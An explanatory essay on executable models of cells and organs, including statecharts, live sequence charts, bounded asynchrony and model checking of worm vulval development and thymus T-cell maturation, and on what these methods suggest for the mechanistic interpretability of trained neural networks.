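# Executable models of living cells and organs as a guide to understanding neural networks

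## Reactive systems, evolved systems and trained networks

Executable biology studies living cells and organs by writing programs that behave like them. Since about 2001, computer scientists and biologists have written such programs for immune cells, the developing pancreas and parts of a tiny worm, mostly in languages that engineers use for machines such as aircraft controllers. Each program is a hypothesis about how the cells work. If the program does something that nobody has seen real cells do, either the hypothesis is wrong or real cells do it too and nobody has observed it yet.

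Artificial neural networks, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to present a similar problem. Their developers train them on data instead of programming them, and no one can explain in much detail how the finished networks arrive at their answers. Whether the methods for reverse-engineering cells can help to reverse-engineer trained networks depends a good deal on how alike the two kinds of system are.

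### Reactive systems and state machines

In the early 1980s the computer scientist David Harel began advising Israel Aircraft Industries, which was building a fighter aircraft, the Lavi. Its specification, a statement of what a system is supposed to do, made before the system exists, filled two heavy volumes. The engineers could state exactly how the radar measured the distance to a target. But in *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) recalls that when he asked what would happen if the pilot pressed a certain button, an engineer would find the answer in one volume and a colleague would find a clause in the other that gave a different answer for when a missile was locked on a ground target. After five or six such questions the engineers had to call the air force, and after eight or nine the air force did not know either.

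Harel and Pnueli (1985), in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, named the class of systems that causes this trouble. A reactive system keeps receiving inputs, and its behaviour depends on their order and timing as well as their values. Pnueli (1990) contrasts such systems with programs that produce a final result and stop. His examples of reactive systems include operating systems and the controllers of industrial plants.

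A lift controller is a familiar case. Suppose a lift is climbing from the ground floor to the fifth when someone on the third floor presses the call button. The lift stops on its way up if the press comes in time, but if the same signal comes a second too late, the lift goes past and the person waits for it to come back.

People usually describe such behaviour as a finite state machine, which is a fixed list of states with rules for which events move the system from one state to another. A very crude lift needs three states.

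| Current state | A call comes from another floor | The lift arrives | The door timer runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, doors shut | Moving | no change | no change |
| Moving | no change | Doors open | no change |
| Doors open | no change | no change | Waiting, doors shut |

In this machine, a call that comes while the doors are open has no effect, then or later, because a state machine has no memory apart from its current state. The designer can fix this only by adding states, such as "doors open, call pending", and the number of states grows quickly. A building with ten floors has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations of floors with and without a pending call, not counting the lift's position. Harel found that the Lavi engineers thought in states too (the aircraft was in "air-ground mode" until some event put it into "air-air mode"), but a single flat list of them would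 have been unusable. His remedy was the statechart, a state-machine diagram in which states can contain other states and several parts can be active at once.

### Cells as reactive systems

In *Biology as Reactivity*, Fisher, Harel and Henzinger (2011) claim that the living cell is the ultimate example of a reactive system. They acknowledge that the description fits some parts of biology poorly, such as the structure of chemicals.

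A cell is alive, although none of its molecules is. A gene is a stretch of the cell's DNA. Some genes act as instructions for making proteins, the molecules that carry out many of the cell's functions, and many others help to control other genes, as MedlinePlus explains in *What is a gene?* Nearly every cell in a person's body has the same genes, but muscle and nerve look and work differently because different genes are active in them, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. Biologists say that a cell "expresses" the genes it is using.

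Fisher, Harel and Henzinger describe this in programming terms. The genes a cell is expressing are its control state, which determines what the cell does now. The amounts of its various proteins are its data state. Proteins also affect which genes the cell expresses next, so each state helps produce the one that follows.

Cells also affect one another through signals, which are typically molecules that one cell releases or displays and that cause a change in another. Signals play a large part in differentiation, in which a dividing cell gives rise to cells of different types. The other part, more common in the very early embryo, is uneven division, in which the two daughter cells inherit different contents. In one well-known case of signalling, two neighbouring cells begin with equal amounts of two proteins, Notch and Delta. Delta on one cell activates Notch on its neighbour. Over time one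 cell comes to express Delta and the other Notch, and the two take on quite different roles. Because the cells have the same genes and the same starting point, a small difference in timing can be enough to decide which becomes which.

To find out what a gene does, biologists often inactivate or remove it and see what changes in the organism, an experiment called a knockout. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, in its glossary entry *Knockout* (2026), says only that this "often" allows scientists to learn something about the gene's function.

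### Programs in place of equations

Biologists had computer models long before executable ones, and most of those were sets of differential equations. Suppose that a signal of strength *S* causes a cell to make a protein, and write *P* for the amount of the protein. A simple equation for its rate of change is

d*P*/d*t* = *aS* − *bP*

where *a* is the rate of production per unit of signal and *b* the rate at which the protein breaks down. Under a steady signal the amount settles at *aS*/*b*. The equation gives amounts and times, provided that somebody has measured *a* and *b*.

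An executable model of the same cell might have two states, "protein absent" and "protein present", and two rules: it switches to "present" when the signal arrives, and to "absent" when the signal has stopped. Building the model doesn't require knowing any rates, but it can predict only which events can follow which, not concentrations or how long anything takes.

Fisher and Henzinger (2007), in *Executable cell biology*, distinguish executable models from equations by what each consists of. An equation describes a relationship between quantities without specifying how a computer should solve it. An executable model is already a list of steps for a machine to carry out, so it can be run without first devising a way to simulate it. They note that this removes the gap between a model made of equations and the computer's approximate solution, but introduces a gap between the model and the living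 cell, because the program leaves so much out.

One example is the vulva of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which forms when a few similar cells take on different fates. A model made of equations predicted the speed of reactions between the cells and roughly when their fates are settled. Executable models of the same process made complementary predictions about the order and timing of the signalling events, and predicted new interactions between two signalling pathways.

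The choice between programs and equations depends largely on the data. Fisher and Henzinger (2006) argued in *Executable Biology* that programs suit biology far better than physics, because biologists often know that one thing triggers another without knowing any rates. A program can also be nondeterministic, meaning that it allows several outcomes from the same start. This matters for cells that may take either of two fates, because an equation for the average cell would describe a state halfway between them that does not exist. Fisher, Harel and Henzinger acknowledge that a nondeterministic model gives the possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

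### Trained networks

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers, arranged in layers that each work on the output of the layer before. The weights set the strength of the connections inside the network and ordinarily stay fixed once training is finished. The activations are the values that the network's components produce for a particular input, so they change with every prompt.

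Nobody knows how to choose good weights by hand. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes, developers begin with random ones and have the model predict the next word in snippets of text, trillions of times over. After each attempt an algorithm nudges the weights so that the right word becomes slightly more likely. The standard method is gradient descent. It measures the model's error as a single number, the loss *L*, and works out for each weight *w* how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Then it moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

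*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size. If the slope for some weight is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02.

Most language models are transformers, a design whose layers each contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that what the model computes at one word can draw on another. The second kind, multi-layer perceptrons, transform the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, stress that the components work by addition. Each one takes in a running list of numbers and adds its own contribution:

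output of layer = input + attention + perceptron

An experimenter can therefore delete one contribution and let the rest of the computation run. This is an ablation, the removal or silencing of one part of a system to see what changes. It is the closest equivalent in a network to a gene knockout. (Biologists also use "ablation" for destroying a cell.) Components downstream receive an altered input, so the deletion can change much more than the missing term.

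Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts perform. Barez and colleagues require such work to study the model's internals and to establish causes by intervening on them, for instance by ablation. The result is often a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a particular behaviour.

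All this rests on a belief, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it, that networks have a mechanistic description which humans can understand. Researchers disagree about how complete a description to aim for. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse engineering to narrower practical problems.

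### What evolved and trained systems share

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares evolution with the training of language models. Evolution follows simple principles but has produced very intricate mechanisms. Training algorithms are also simple, and the mechanisms they produce inside language models appear to be quite complex. The two processes differ in that gradient descent computes a direction of improvement for every weight, whereas mutations are not aimed at improvement. But both favour whatever performs well, and neither starts from a plan of the parts.

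Neither a worm nor a network comes with a specification. A training objective such as "predict the next word" only determines how to score an answer, much as survival and reproduction determine which animals leave descendants. It does not determine what the system should do in a given situation or which part should do it. Developers also write down how they want an assistant to behave, but those documents concern its answers, not its internal workings. Harel's engineers could call the air force with questions, but a worm or a network has no author to ask. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) says that the strategies the company's models learn are inscrutable even to the people who trained them.

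Parts of a cell or a trained network may therefore serve no purpose, whereas an engineer who finds an odd component in the Lavi's radar can reasonably assume that someone wanted it there. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra describes image classifiers in which single neurons respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers intervened during training to keep such neurons from forming, even though their selectivity makes it seem that the network relies on them. Saphra suggests that such structures may be vestigial, left over from an early stage of training.

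### Where they differ

The most obvious difference is that researchers have far more access to a trained network than to a living cell. Fisher, Harel and Henzinger wrote in 2011 that biological systems are messy and noisy, and that experimenters often cannot measure the exact amount of a gene or protein in a single cell. Anyone who holds a network's weights can read all of them, record every activation, and repeat a run exactly by fixing the random choices. They can also ablate the same network a thousand times without damaging the original. A network is already a program, so researchers do not need an executable model to run it, but they lack a version they can understand.

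In practice, access is more limited than this suggests. Saphra points out that companies seldom give outsiders access to their models, and even more rarely release checkpoints from intermediate stages of training.

Full access to a network's internals has not been enough to explain how it works. Quanta Magazine remarks that any neuroscientist would envy this wealth of data, but that it does not amount to an explanation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find that neuroscience and interpretability face the same bottlenecks in getting from observations to mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues, working inside the company that made the model, got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

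Biologists have an advantage too, because they know what many of the parts are. An artificial neuron has a boundary, as a cell does, but it often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers look instead for "features", patterns of activation that correspond to a single concept. Lindsey and colleagues liken features to cells but warn against taking the comparison too literally, because features, unlike cells, are not well defined. Interpretability researchers may therefore have to justify their list of parts, whereas someone who models the worm's vulva can begin with a list of cells.

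### Science or engineering?

The tools of executable biology come from engineering, but Fisher, Harel and Henzinger, following the computer scientist Luca Cardelli, explain that scientists use them differently. Engineers start with a model, such as a blueprint or a specification, and build a system to match it, so if the two disagree, the system is wrong. Scientists model a system that already exists, such as a cell, and any disagreement means the model is wrong. Success is provisional in both cases, because the machine may contain a bug that no test has found and later evidence may contradict the theory.

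Reverse engineering belongs with science, despite its name. Model checking is an automatic search of all the behaviours a model allows. If it finds that a lift can move with its doors open, the engineer repairs the controller. If it finds a pattern of cells that no one has ever seen in a worm, the modeller changes the program or goes back to the laboratory to look for the pattern. Fisher, Harel and Henzinger even write that correctness "really has no meaning in biology", and would rather measure properties such as robustness.

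Networks are a less clear-cut case because their developers want them to behave in particular ways. If a circuit predicts one answer and the network gives another, the circuit is wrong, just as it would be in biology. But if the network's answer is dangerous advice, the developer will say that the network is faulty and retrain it. Fisher, Harel and Henzinger describe a similar mixture in software projects and genetic engineering, where the model and the system both keep changing and people alternate between correcting one and correcting the other. Still, what the developer wanted is not evidence of how the network came to give the advice, so an explanation of that has to fit the network as it is.

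## How an executable model of cells is built and checked

### Six cells and three fates

The standard test case for executable models is the vulva of *C. elegans*, the opening through which the worm lays its eggs. Only a few cells take part in forming it, and biologists have spent decades destroying those cells, mutating their genes and recording the results.

The vulva develops from a row of six precursor cells, P3.p to P8.p. Each can take any of three fates, and only cells with fate 1 or 2 go on to form the vulva. In a normal worm, the six fates are always 3-3-2-1-2-3, in order.

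Two signals largely determine which fate each cell adopts. The inductive signal comes from the anchor cell, which lies in the gonad beside P6.p. P6.p therefore receives a high level of it, P5.p and P7.p a medium level, and the other three very little. A cell that responds to the inductive signal sends a lateral signal, which pushes its immediate neighbours away from fate 1 and towards fate 2. The receptor for the lateral signal is the worm's version of Notch, encoded by the gene *lin-12*.

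This sets up a race inside P5.p and P7.p. The inductive signal pushes them towards fate 1 and the lateral signal from P6.p pushes them towards fate 2. In normal worms the lateral signal always wins.

A group of genes, including *lin-15*, stops the skin around the six cells from also producing the inductive signal. In a worm with a broken *lin-15*, all six cells receive the signal at about the same time, even if the anchor cell is gone. Most of the modellers' difficulties and most of their interesting results came from this mutant.

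### Statecharts

In 1989 the biologists Sternberg and Horvitz summarised what they knew about these signals in a diagram, with arrows for activation and bars for inhibition. Fisher, Piterman and colleagues turned that diagram into a statechart in *Computational insights into Caenorhabditis elegans vulval development* (2005), and deliberately added no later data.

They drew one chart for a precursor cell, and the program runs six copies of it. The chart has five parts that are active in parallel. Three of them track, respectively, the cell's progress towards a fate, the lateral signal and the activity of *lin-12*. The other two record whether mutations have disabled *lin-15* or the genes that carry the inductive signal. The first three parts have six, two and four states, so the modeller draws 12 boxes for them. A flat state machine, like the table for the lift, would need a separate state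 for each of the 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 combinations.

The chart also uses nested states. If the genes that carry the inductive signal work, the cell is in the state "not mutated", which contains a smaller chart that leads from "off" to "partly on" or "on". If a mutation has disabled the genes, the cell is in the state "mutated" and none of the inner states applies. Nesting saves the modeller from writing "unless the pathway is broken" beside every arrow.

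An event in one part of the chart can cause changes in others. When the inductive pathway switches fully on, it produces the event "high vulval signal". This event moves *lin-12* from "medium" to "low", which makes the cell less able to respond to its neighbours, and moves the lateral signal from "off" to "on". The software tool Rhapsody translates the finished chart into ordinary code and highlights the active states while the code runs.

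### Live sequence charts

A statechart has to cover everything that one kind of object can do. Much of what biologists know comes in smaller pieces, of the form "if this happens, that follows", and a live sequence chart records one such piece. It has a prechart and a main chart, and whenever the events in the prechart occur, those in the main chart must follow. Live sequence charts can also express events that may happen and sequences that must never happen, as Sadot, Fisher and colleagues explain in *Towards Verified Biological Models*.

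Kam, Kugler and colleagues (2008), in *A scenario-based approach to modeling development*, used live sequence charts to encode three 1980s papers on the worm's vulva. A biologist can add to the model without writing code, through a method called "play-in". The user opens a picture of the worm, clicks on P6.p to give it fate 1, makes it send the lateral signal to P7.p, and gives P7.p fate 2. The Play-Engine software turns these clicks into a chart that applies from then on.

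"Play-out" means running the charts. The Play-Engine monitors all the precharts, and when the events in one have occurred, it carries out the main chart, which may trigger others. If two charts contradict each other, it alerts the user. In one run that Kam and colleagues describe, the user destroyed P5.p and P6.p at the start. As the model's clock advanced, the remaining cells moved towards the gap according to partly random rules. P7.p moved into P6.p's place, and P4.p moved half a cell's distance. P7.p was now beside the anchor cell and took fate 1. The others were too far from both the anchor cell and P7.p, and took fate 3.

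The model contains 86 charts of rules and 260 charts of observations, and only the rules determine how it runs. Kam and colleagues stored "P6.p takes fate 1" as an observation about particular experiments because it doesn't hold when the anchor cell is missing. The rule behind it is that any cell that receives a high inductive signal takes fate 1. If the observations could also determine how the program runs, it would reproduce them whatever the rules were, so a match between the two would not test the rules.

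In *Combining State-based and Scenario-based Approaches in Modeling Biological Systems*, Fisher, Harel and colleagues (2004) compare observations to an engineer's requirements, and the proposed mechanism to the design that has to meet them. They suggest using live sequence charts for the observations and statecharts for the mechanism. Researchers then run every experiment in both the worm and the model.

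Biologists infer a model's rules from observations, so if the model reproduces those observations, this shows only that their explanation fits the evidence it was based on. Without an executable model, they have to check that fit in their heads. Predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has done yet is a harder test.

### A three-cell example

The rules alone do not determine what a model does. The modeller also has to decide when each cell acts. A toy model with three cells in a row, far simpler than any published one, is enough to show why this matters. All three cells run the same program. On its turn, a cell that has no fate yet does the first of these things that applies:

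1. If a neighbour is sending the lateral signal, take fate 2.
2. If the inductive signal is high, take fate 1 and start sending the lateral signal.
3. If the inductive signal is medium, wait for one turn, and on the next turn take fate 1 and start sending the lateral signal.
4. If there is no inductive signal, wait for two turns, and on the next turn take fate 3.

A cell never changes its fate once it has one.

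Suppose the middle cell gets a high inductive signal, its neighbours get a medium one, and all three cells act at the same time. On the first turn, the middle cell takes fate 1 and starts sending a lateral signal, while the outer cells wait. On the second turn, the outer cells receive it and take fate 2. The result is 2-1-2, as in the middle of a normal vulva. If the anchor cell, which sends the inductive signal, is missing, as when a biologist destroys it with a laser, no cell sends a lateral signal and all three take fate 3.

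When all three cells receive a high signal, roughly as in the *lin-15* mutant, their fates depend on the order in which they move. If they move together, none of them is receiving a lateral signal on its first turn, so all three take fate 1, and the lateral signals arrive too late to change anything. If the middle cell moves slightly before the others, it takes fate 1 and pushes both neighbours to fate 2. If the left cell moves first, the middle cell takes fate 2, and the right cell, whose only neighbour is not signalling, takes fate 1.

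### Synchronous, asynchronous and bounded-asynchronous execution

In synchronous execution, all components take each step at the same time. When three neighbouring cells each receive a high signal, the model then gives all three fate 1 (1-1-1), but in real worms two neighbouring cells very rarely both have fate 1.

In asynchronous execution, the components move one at a time, in any order. There is no limit on how many turns one component can take before another gets its first. This breaks the tie between the three cells but can produce a wrong result in the normal case. An outer cell with a medium signal may get two turns before the middle cell gets any. The outer cell then takes fate 1, the middle cell takes fate 2, and the result is 1-2-1, which does not happen in a normal worm.

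Fisher, Henzinger and colleagues (2008), in *Bounded asynchrony*, proposed a compromise that limits how many steps one component can get ahead of the others. In its simplest form, every cell moves exactly once per round, in any order, and the order can change from round to round. Cells may also move at the same time.

| Inductive signal to the three cells | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Bounded-asynchronous |
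|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, high, medium | 2-1-2 | 2-1-2 or 1-2-1 | 2-1-2 |
| None | 3-3-3 | 3-3-3 | 3-3-3 |
| High, high, high | 1-1-1 | 2-1-2 or 1-2-1 | 2-1-2 or 1-2-1, or neighbours that both have fate 1 if they move at the same moment |

The bound also makes it possible for a precursor cell to stop waiting for a lateral signal. It has to stop eventually, because an isolated cell takes fate 1. Under full asynchrony, a missing signal could mean either that the cell has no neighbours or that its neighbour hasn't had a turn yet. With a bound, a signal that is still missing after enough rounds isn't coming.

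Letting the cells take turns at random would not have worked either. Fisher and colleagues consider two neighbours, one of which has a head start and should therefore always get fate 1. If each turn goes to either cell with equal probability, the slower cell has a 1 in 16 chance of taking four turns in a row and getting fate 1, which never happens in the worm. Exact ties would also have probability zero, although real neighbours occasionally both get fate 1.

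No part of a worm assigns turns to its cells, but Fisher and colleagues show that the same behaviour would arise if every cell had an internal clock and acted at an unpredictable moment within a short window near the end of each time unit. They offer this as a possible explanation biologists could test, but bounded asynchrony does not depend on it.

### Low, medium and high

The toy model uses levels of signal instead of concentrations, as published models do where reaction rates are unknown. *Predictive Modeling of Signaling Crosstalk during C. elegans Vulval Development* (Fisher, Piterman and colleagues, 2007) gives the inductive signal four levels (off, low, medium and high) and the lateral signal only two. By contrast, one model of the networks around a single growth factor used 499 equations to describe 828 reactions, according to Laursen's *Nature* feature *Biological logic* (2009).

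A model with coarse levels is an abstraction, a simpler system that preserves chosen properties of a more detailed one. *Biology as Reactivity* distinguishes this from an approximation, which is good if its numbers are close to the true ones. For example, if the chosen property is that event A is never followed by event B, a model can preserve it while being badly wrong about amounts, and a model with tiny numerical errors can violate it.

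Modellers treat time in the same way. The 2005 statechart contains delays of 5, 10 and 15 milliseconds, although the real process takes hours. Fisher and colleagues chose the numbers only to put events in the right order, so the 15 could be any number greater than 10.

A model with coarse levels may be unable to represent a mutation that only weakens a pathway, as some mutations affecting the worm's vulva do.

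### Simulation and model checking

A simulation, or in silico experiment, runs a model once and produces one outcome. If the model is deterministic, one run for each starting condition is enough. Under bounded asynchrony, the same start can lead to many different runs. Three cells can complete a round in 13 ways, counting ties. Fisher and colleagues estimated about 4,000 ways for six cells, and about 10<sup>36</sup> possible executions of their whole 2007 model. Simulation can show that an outcome is possible, but in a model like this it can't show that an outcome never happens.

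Model checking can cover every execution of a model because it explores states instead of individual executions. A state is the values of all the model's variables at one moment. The checker starts with the initial states, works out every state that can come next, then every state that can follow those, and stops when it finds no new ones. Fisher and Henzinger point out that this is effective because a model usually has many more executions than states. The 10<sup>36</sup> executions of the 2007 model pass through only about 92,000 states.

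The modeller supplies a property, and the checker either confirms that it always holds or returns a counterexample, a run that violates it. In the toy model, with three high signals, the property might be "two neighbours never both take fate 1". The checker would return a run in which two neighbours move at the same moment. If the modeller forbids simultaneous moves, the property holds. Fisher and colleagues verified the same thing for longer rows of cells in a similar model.

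Model checking can take a lot of computation because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of cells. Even with a standard method of saving memory, a row of nine cells needed more than 10 gigabytes. Fisher and colleagues reduced the computation by using the fact that only neighbouring cells communicate. If two cells at opposite ends of the row swap turns, the result is often the same, so the checker needs to try only one order. Kam and colleagues considered their model too large and complex for model checking and ran it repeatedly instead.

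### Other languages

Statecharts, live sequence charts and Reactive Modules, the text-based language of the 2007 model, suit cells whose behaviour biologists understand in outline but not in numbers. Other languages suit other problems. Boolean networks treat every gene or protein as either on or off, and switch it on when the active influences in favour outnumber those against. They are good for finding the stable states of a large network, such as the one that controls cell division in yeast. Petri nets move tokens between places, where a token can stand for a molecule, and work well for chains of chemical reactions such as the one by which bacteria make the amino acid tryptophan. Fisher and Henzinger note that neither Boolean networks nor Petri nets let modellers build large models from smaller ones. Process calculi, which computer scientists designed for networks of communicating programs,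 run a separate process for each molecule. They suit reactions in which chance matters, but *Biology as Reactivity* describes them as weak at representing interactions between whole cells. Rule-based languages describe what happens at a single binding site on a molecule without mentioning the state of the rest of the molecule, which keeps a model short when large molecules can combine in many ways.

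### What the first models found

The first of these models described how a T cell, a type of immune cell, becomes active. Kam, Cohen and Harel built it using statecharts in *The Immune System as a Reactive System* (2001). Pnueli reports in *Applications of Formal Methods in Biology* (2002) that verification then exposed a flaw in the model, which the researchers corrected. He mentions no new prediction about T cells and no laboratory test. The result was still encouraging, because a method for finding errors in engineered systems had also worked on a model of a living cell. The same group later built larger, animated models of whole organs.

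For the vulva, Kam and colleagues ran their live sequence charts more than 450 times and compared the outcomes with the 260 observations. The model failed to reproduce 23 results, not counting experiments on later cell divisions, which it did not cover. Most of these came from mutants whose inductive pathway works partially, whereas in the model a mutated pathway does not work at all. A few were very rare outcomes that biologists can't explain either.

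They also used the model to examine an old dispute about fate 2. Under the "graded" hypothesis, a medium inductive signal produces fate 2 directly. Under the "sequential" hypothesis, a cell takes fate 2 only because a neighbour with fate 1 sends it the lateral signal. The full model includes both mechanisms, and the researchers could disable either by switching off two rules. Without the graded mechanism, the model failed on seven more results, all cases where a cell took fate 2 with no fate-1 neighbour. Without the lateral signal, it failed on 21, because it could not easily produce patterns in which fates 1 and 2 alternate. So neither hypothesis alone explains the results, at least given the other 84 rules. The manuscript also describes a laboratory follow-up that confirmed a previously untested hypothesis and led to the discovery that precursor cells in *lin-15* mutants take fate 1 early.

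Fisher and colleagues ran the 2005 statechart under the conditions of the original experiments and revised it whenever it produced the wrong cell fates. Because the model is deterministic, they did not need a model checker to cover every possible outcome. This work exposed two gaps in the diagram by Sternberg and Horvitz. The first concerned the race in P5.p and P7.p. The diagram contained no timing, but the program gave the right pattern only if a high inductive signal acted faster than a medium one. The researchers therefore added a delay and predicted that real cells respond sooner to a high signal.

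The second gap was the tie from the three-cell example. When the researchers simulated a *lin-15* mutant with no anchor cell, all six cells took fate 1. The cells had all reduced their ability to respond to the lateral signal at the same moment, so the signals had no effect when they arrived.

Fisher and colleagues repaired the model by adapting a published solution to a computer science puzzle. Six philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. They need a procedure that lets everyone eat eventually, although no two neighbours can eat at once. In the repaired model, while one cell is settling on a fate, its neighbours have to wait. The simulations then matched the experiments, except that they couldn't reproduce the variation in *lin-15* mutants, where P8.p sometimes takes fate 1 and sometimes fate 2. Because the model is deterministic,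 it could give only one of these, and it always gave fate 1.

The researchers inferred that worms must have some mechanism that stops neighbouring cells from settling on a fate at the same time. This prediction was weaker than the one about timing, because the problem arose partly from running the model's cells in lockstep. According to the 2008 paper on bounded asynchrony, synchronous models cannot break the symmetry between cells without "additional artificial mechanisms". Under bounded asynchrony, small differences in timing break the symmetry and also reproduce the variation between worms.

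By 2007 biologists knew much more, and Fisher and colleagues built a new model that included four components of the inductive pathway and the *lst* genes, through which the lateral signal blocks that pathway. They checked 24 combinations of mutations, each with and without the anchor cell, for a total of 48 conditions. Biologists had already published results for 22 of these. In 44 of the 48, every possible execution led to the same fates. The four exceptions all involved a broken *lin-15*.

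The checker found one clear mismatch. In worms with a broken *lin-15* and an overactive *lin-12*, the cells far from the anchor cell take either fate 1 or fate 2, but in the model all six cells always took fate 2. The researchers traced this to the *lst* genes, which switched on in all the cells at once and shut down the inductive pathway before any cell could reach fate 1. They proposed that the inductive pathway also inhibits the *lst* genes, and with this link added, the model reproduced all the published patterns. An earlier study supports the proposal, having reported that inductive signalling reduces the activity of some *lst* genes. However, the team did not test the link in the laboratory, and they could have repaired the model in other ways. Laursen reported that an experiment had confirmed one prediction about the *lst* genes and another about timing, but the experiments in the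 paper concern only timing.

The researchers arrived at the prediction about timing by using the checker to test whether a *lin-15* mutant could still have unstable fates if the timing of the lateral signal did not vary. They found that it could not. The model therefore implied that normal worms get a reliable pattern because the inductive pathway becomes active before the lateral one, and that this order should break down in *lin-15* mutants.

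To test this, the team used worms whose cells glow one colour when a marker for fate 1 is active and another when a marker for fate 2 is active. They examined 10 to 12 normal larvae at each of several times between 22 and 28 hours after the larvae resumed growing. In all but one animal, the marker for fate 1 rose in P5.p, P6.p and P7.p before the marker for fate 2 rose substantially in P5.p and P7.p. At least one of the cells far from the anchor cell showed both markers at once in 12 of 22 *lin-15* mutants, but in none of the 21 normal larvae.

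The evidence for the sequence in normal worms is good, although an earlier genetic experiment had already suggested it. The evidence from the mutants is less direct because they develop too slowly for the team to have followed them hour by hour. The team instead examined larvae at one stage, which they judged from anatomy. If the sequence had broken down, one would expect to see both markers in one cell, but seeing them together does not show which pathway became active first.

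Later researchers have modelled the vulva in different ways. Köksal, Pu and colleagues (2013), in *Synthesis of Biological Models from Mutation Experiments*, had a computer construct the program from the results of experiments on mutants. Corson and Siggia (2017), in *Gene-free methodology for cell fate dynamics during development*, left out individual genes and mapped each cell's choice of fate onto a plane defined by the levels of the two signals. Their map accounts for surprising observations that biologists had attributed to signals acting differently in different contexts. Ping and Tang (2015), in *An Atlas of Network Topologies Reveals Design Principles*, searched by computer for every network layout that could produce the vulval pattern. They found three distinct strategies, including one that no earlier study of the vulva had reported. They describe the worm's actual mechanism as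 still controversial.

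## What the models of the thymus, pancreas and gonad found

A model of the worm's vulva has to reproduce the behavior of six cells. In an organ, thousands of cells move, divide and die, and biologists often want to explain a shape or the size of a cell population. Harel and the immunologist Irun Cohen, who had both worked on the 2001 T-cell model, later built models of organs with colleagues, again using statecharts.

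Large models often show emergence, meaning that the parts together produce behaviour that no rule in the program describes. Even striking emergence isn't evidence that a model is right. As with the vulva models, predicting a new result is a harder test than reproducing a known one. The organ models reproduced many known facts, but experiments have clearly confirmed only a few of their predictions.

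### The thymus

T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest. Stem cells arrive there from the bone marrow and develop into immature T cells, or thymocytes, which pass through a series of compartments as they mature. About 97% of thymocytes die. Their survival depends partly on contact with epithelial cells, which are part of the thymus and stay in place.

Efroni, Harel and Cohen (2007), in *Emergent Dynamics of Thymocyte Development and Lineage Determination*, took data about single cells from hundreds of papers and coded them into a simulation. A typical piece of data is which receptors a thymocyte has at a certain stage, and therefore which chemokines (molecules that guide moving cells) it follows. In the simulation, certain regions of the thymus keep secreting a chemokine, which spreads out and fades with distance. Each thymocyte moves towards higher concentrations unless another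 cell is in the way.

Efroni and colleagues call their technique reactive animation. One program runs the statecharts and sends every change to a second program, which draws the cells. While the simulation runs, the user can, for example, alter a cell's receptors, kill cells or trace the path a cell has taken. Someone watching an animation may notice things the researchers hadn't thought to measure, which a table of results would leave out.

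The animation colours the cells according to twelve developmental stages. Thousands of simulated thymocytes settled in roughly the regions where microscope sections show real cells at the same stage. The rules specified which chemokines attract the cells at each stage and where the thymus secretes them, but not the resulting anatomy. Efroni and colleagues concluded that the published data are sufficient to produce the organ's structure. This is useful to know, but the structure was already known and they compared it with the simulation by eye.

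### Removing two receptors

The researchers then simulated two knockouts that biologists had already carried out in mice. Without the receptor CXCR4, the simulated thymocytes stayed close to where they had entered the thymus and stopped developing at an early stage. Published images of mouse tissue show the same thing. *Progressive Changes in CXCR4 Expression That Define Thymocyte Positive Selection Are Dispensable* later reported that mouse thymocytes developed normally if they lost CXCR4 only at a later stage, even when they competed with normal cells. So the receptor seems to matter early, which is also when the simulated cells stopped developing.

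The other receptor, CCR9, was more puzzling. It detects the chemokine CCL25, which draws thymocytes into the cortex, the outer part of the thymus. Yet mice without CCR9 have an almost normal thymus.

In the simulation, crowding compensated for the missing CCR9 receptor, without any backup gene. Cells without the receptor could not follow CCL25, so they gathered near the edge of the organ. But they still moved at random, and as more accumulated, the crowd pushed some into the cortex. There they met epithelial cells by chance and matured to the next stage, at which they could follow a different chemokine. A biologist who had only the knockout result might conclude that CCR9 does very little, and researchers who ablate parts of neural networks can make the same mistake.

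If this explanation is right, cells without CCR9 should do badly when competing with normal cells. Efroni and colleagues put equal numbers of both into the simulated thymus. The normal cells had an overwhelming advantage at first, which later settled at about four mature normal cells for every mature cell without CCR9. They presented this ratio as a prediction because nobody had yet done the experiment.

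Biologists had already done a similar experiment. Efroni and colleagues cite one in which bone marrow without CCR9 was worse than normal marrow at repopulating the thymus of irradiated mice. Wurbel, Malissen and Campbell (2005) published a more detailed version, *Complex regulation of CCR9 at multiple discrete stages of T cell development*, a year before the thymus model appeared. They transplanted mixtures of normal and CCR9-lacking marrow into irradiated mice and examined the mice 6 to 12 weeks later. The marrow without CCR9 was less than a tenth as likely to produce mature circulating T cells.

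Much of that gap arose before the thymocytes began to use CCR9. After that stage, the cells without CCR9 fell behind by a further factor of about three in one type of mature T cell and two in another. These later factors are the fairer comparison with the simulation, because it started with equal numbers of cells inside the thymus. The simulated ratio of four to one is in the right direction and not far off in size. However, the direction was already known, so only the exact ratio and the early peak were new predictions.

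Wurbel and colleagues also found that the two earliest groups of thymocytes they tested do not respond to CCL25. But Efroni and colleagues state that thymocytes at the first stage migrate towards CCL25, citing an older paper that also had Wurbel as first author. The model therefore seems to have produced realistic anatomy from data that included at least one doubtful item, so realistic anatomy does not confirm every rule in the model.

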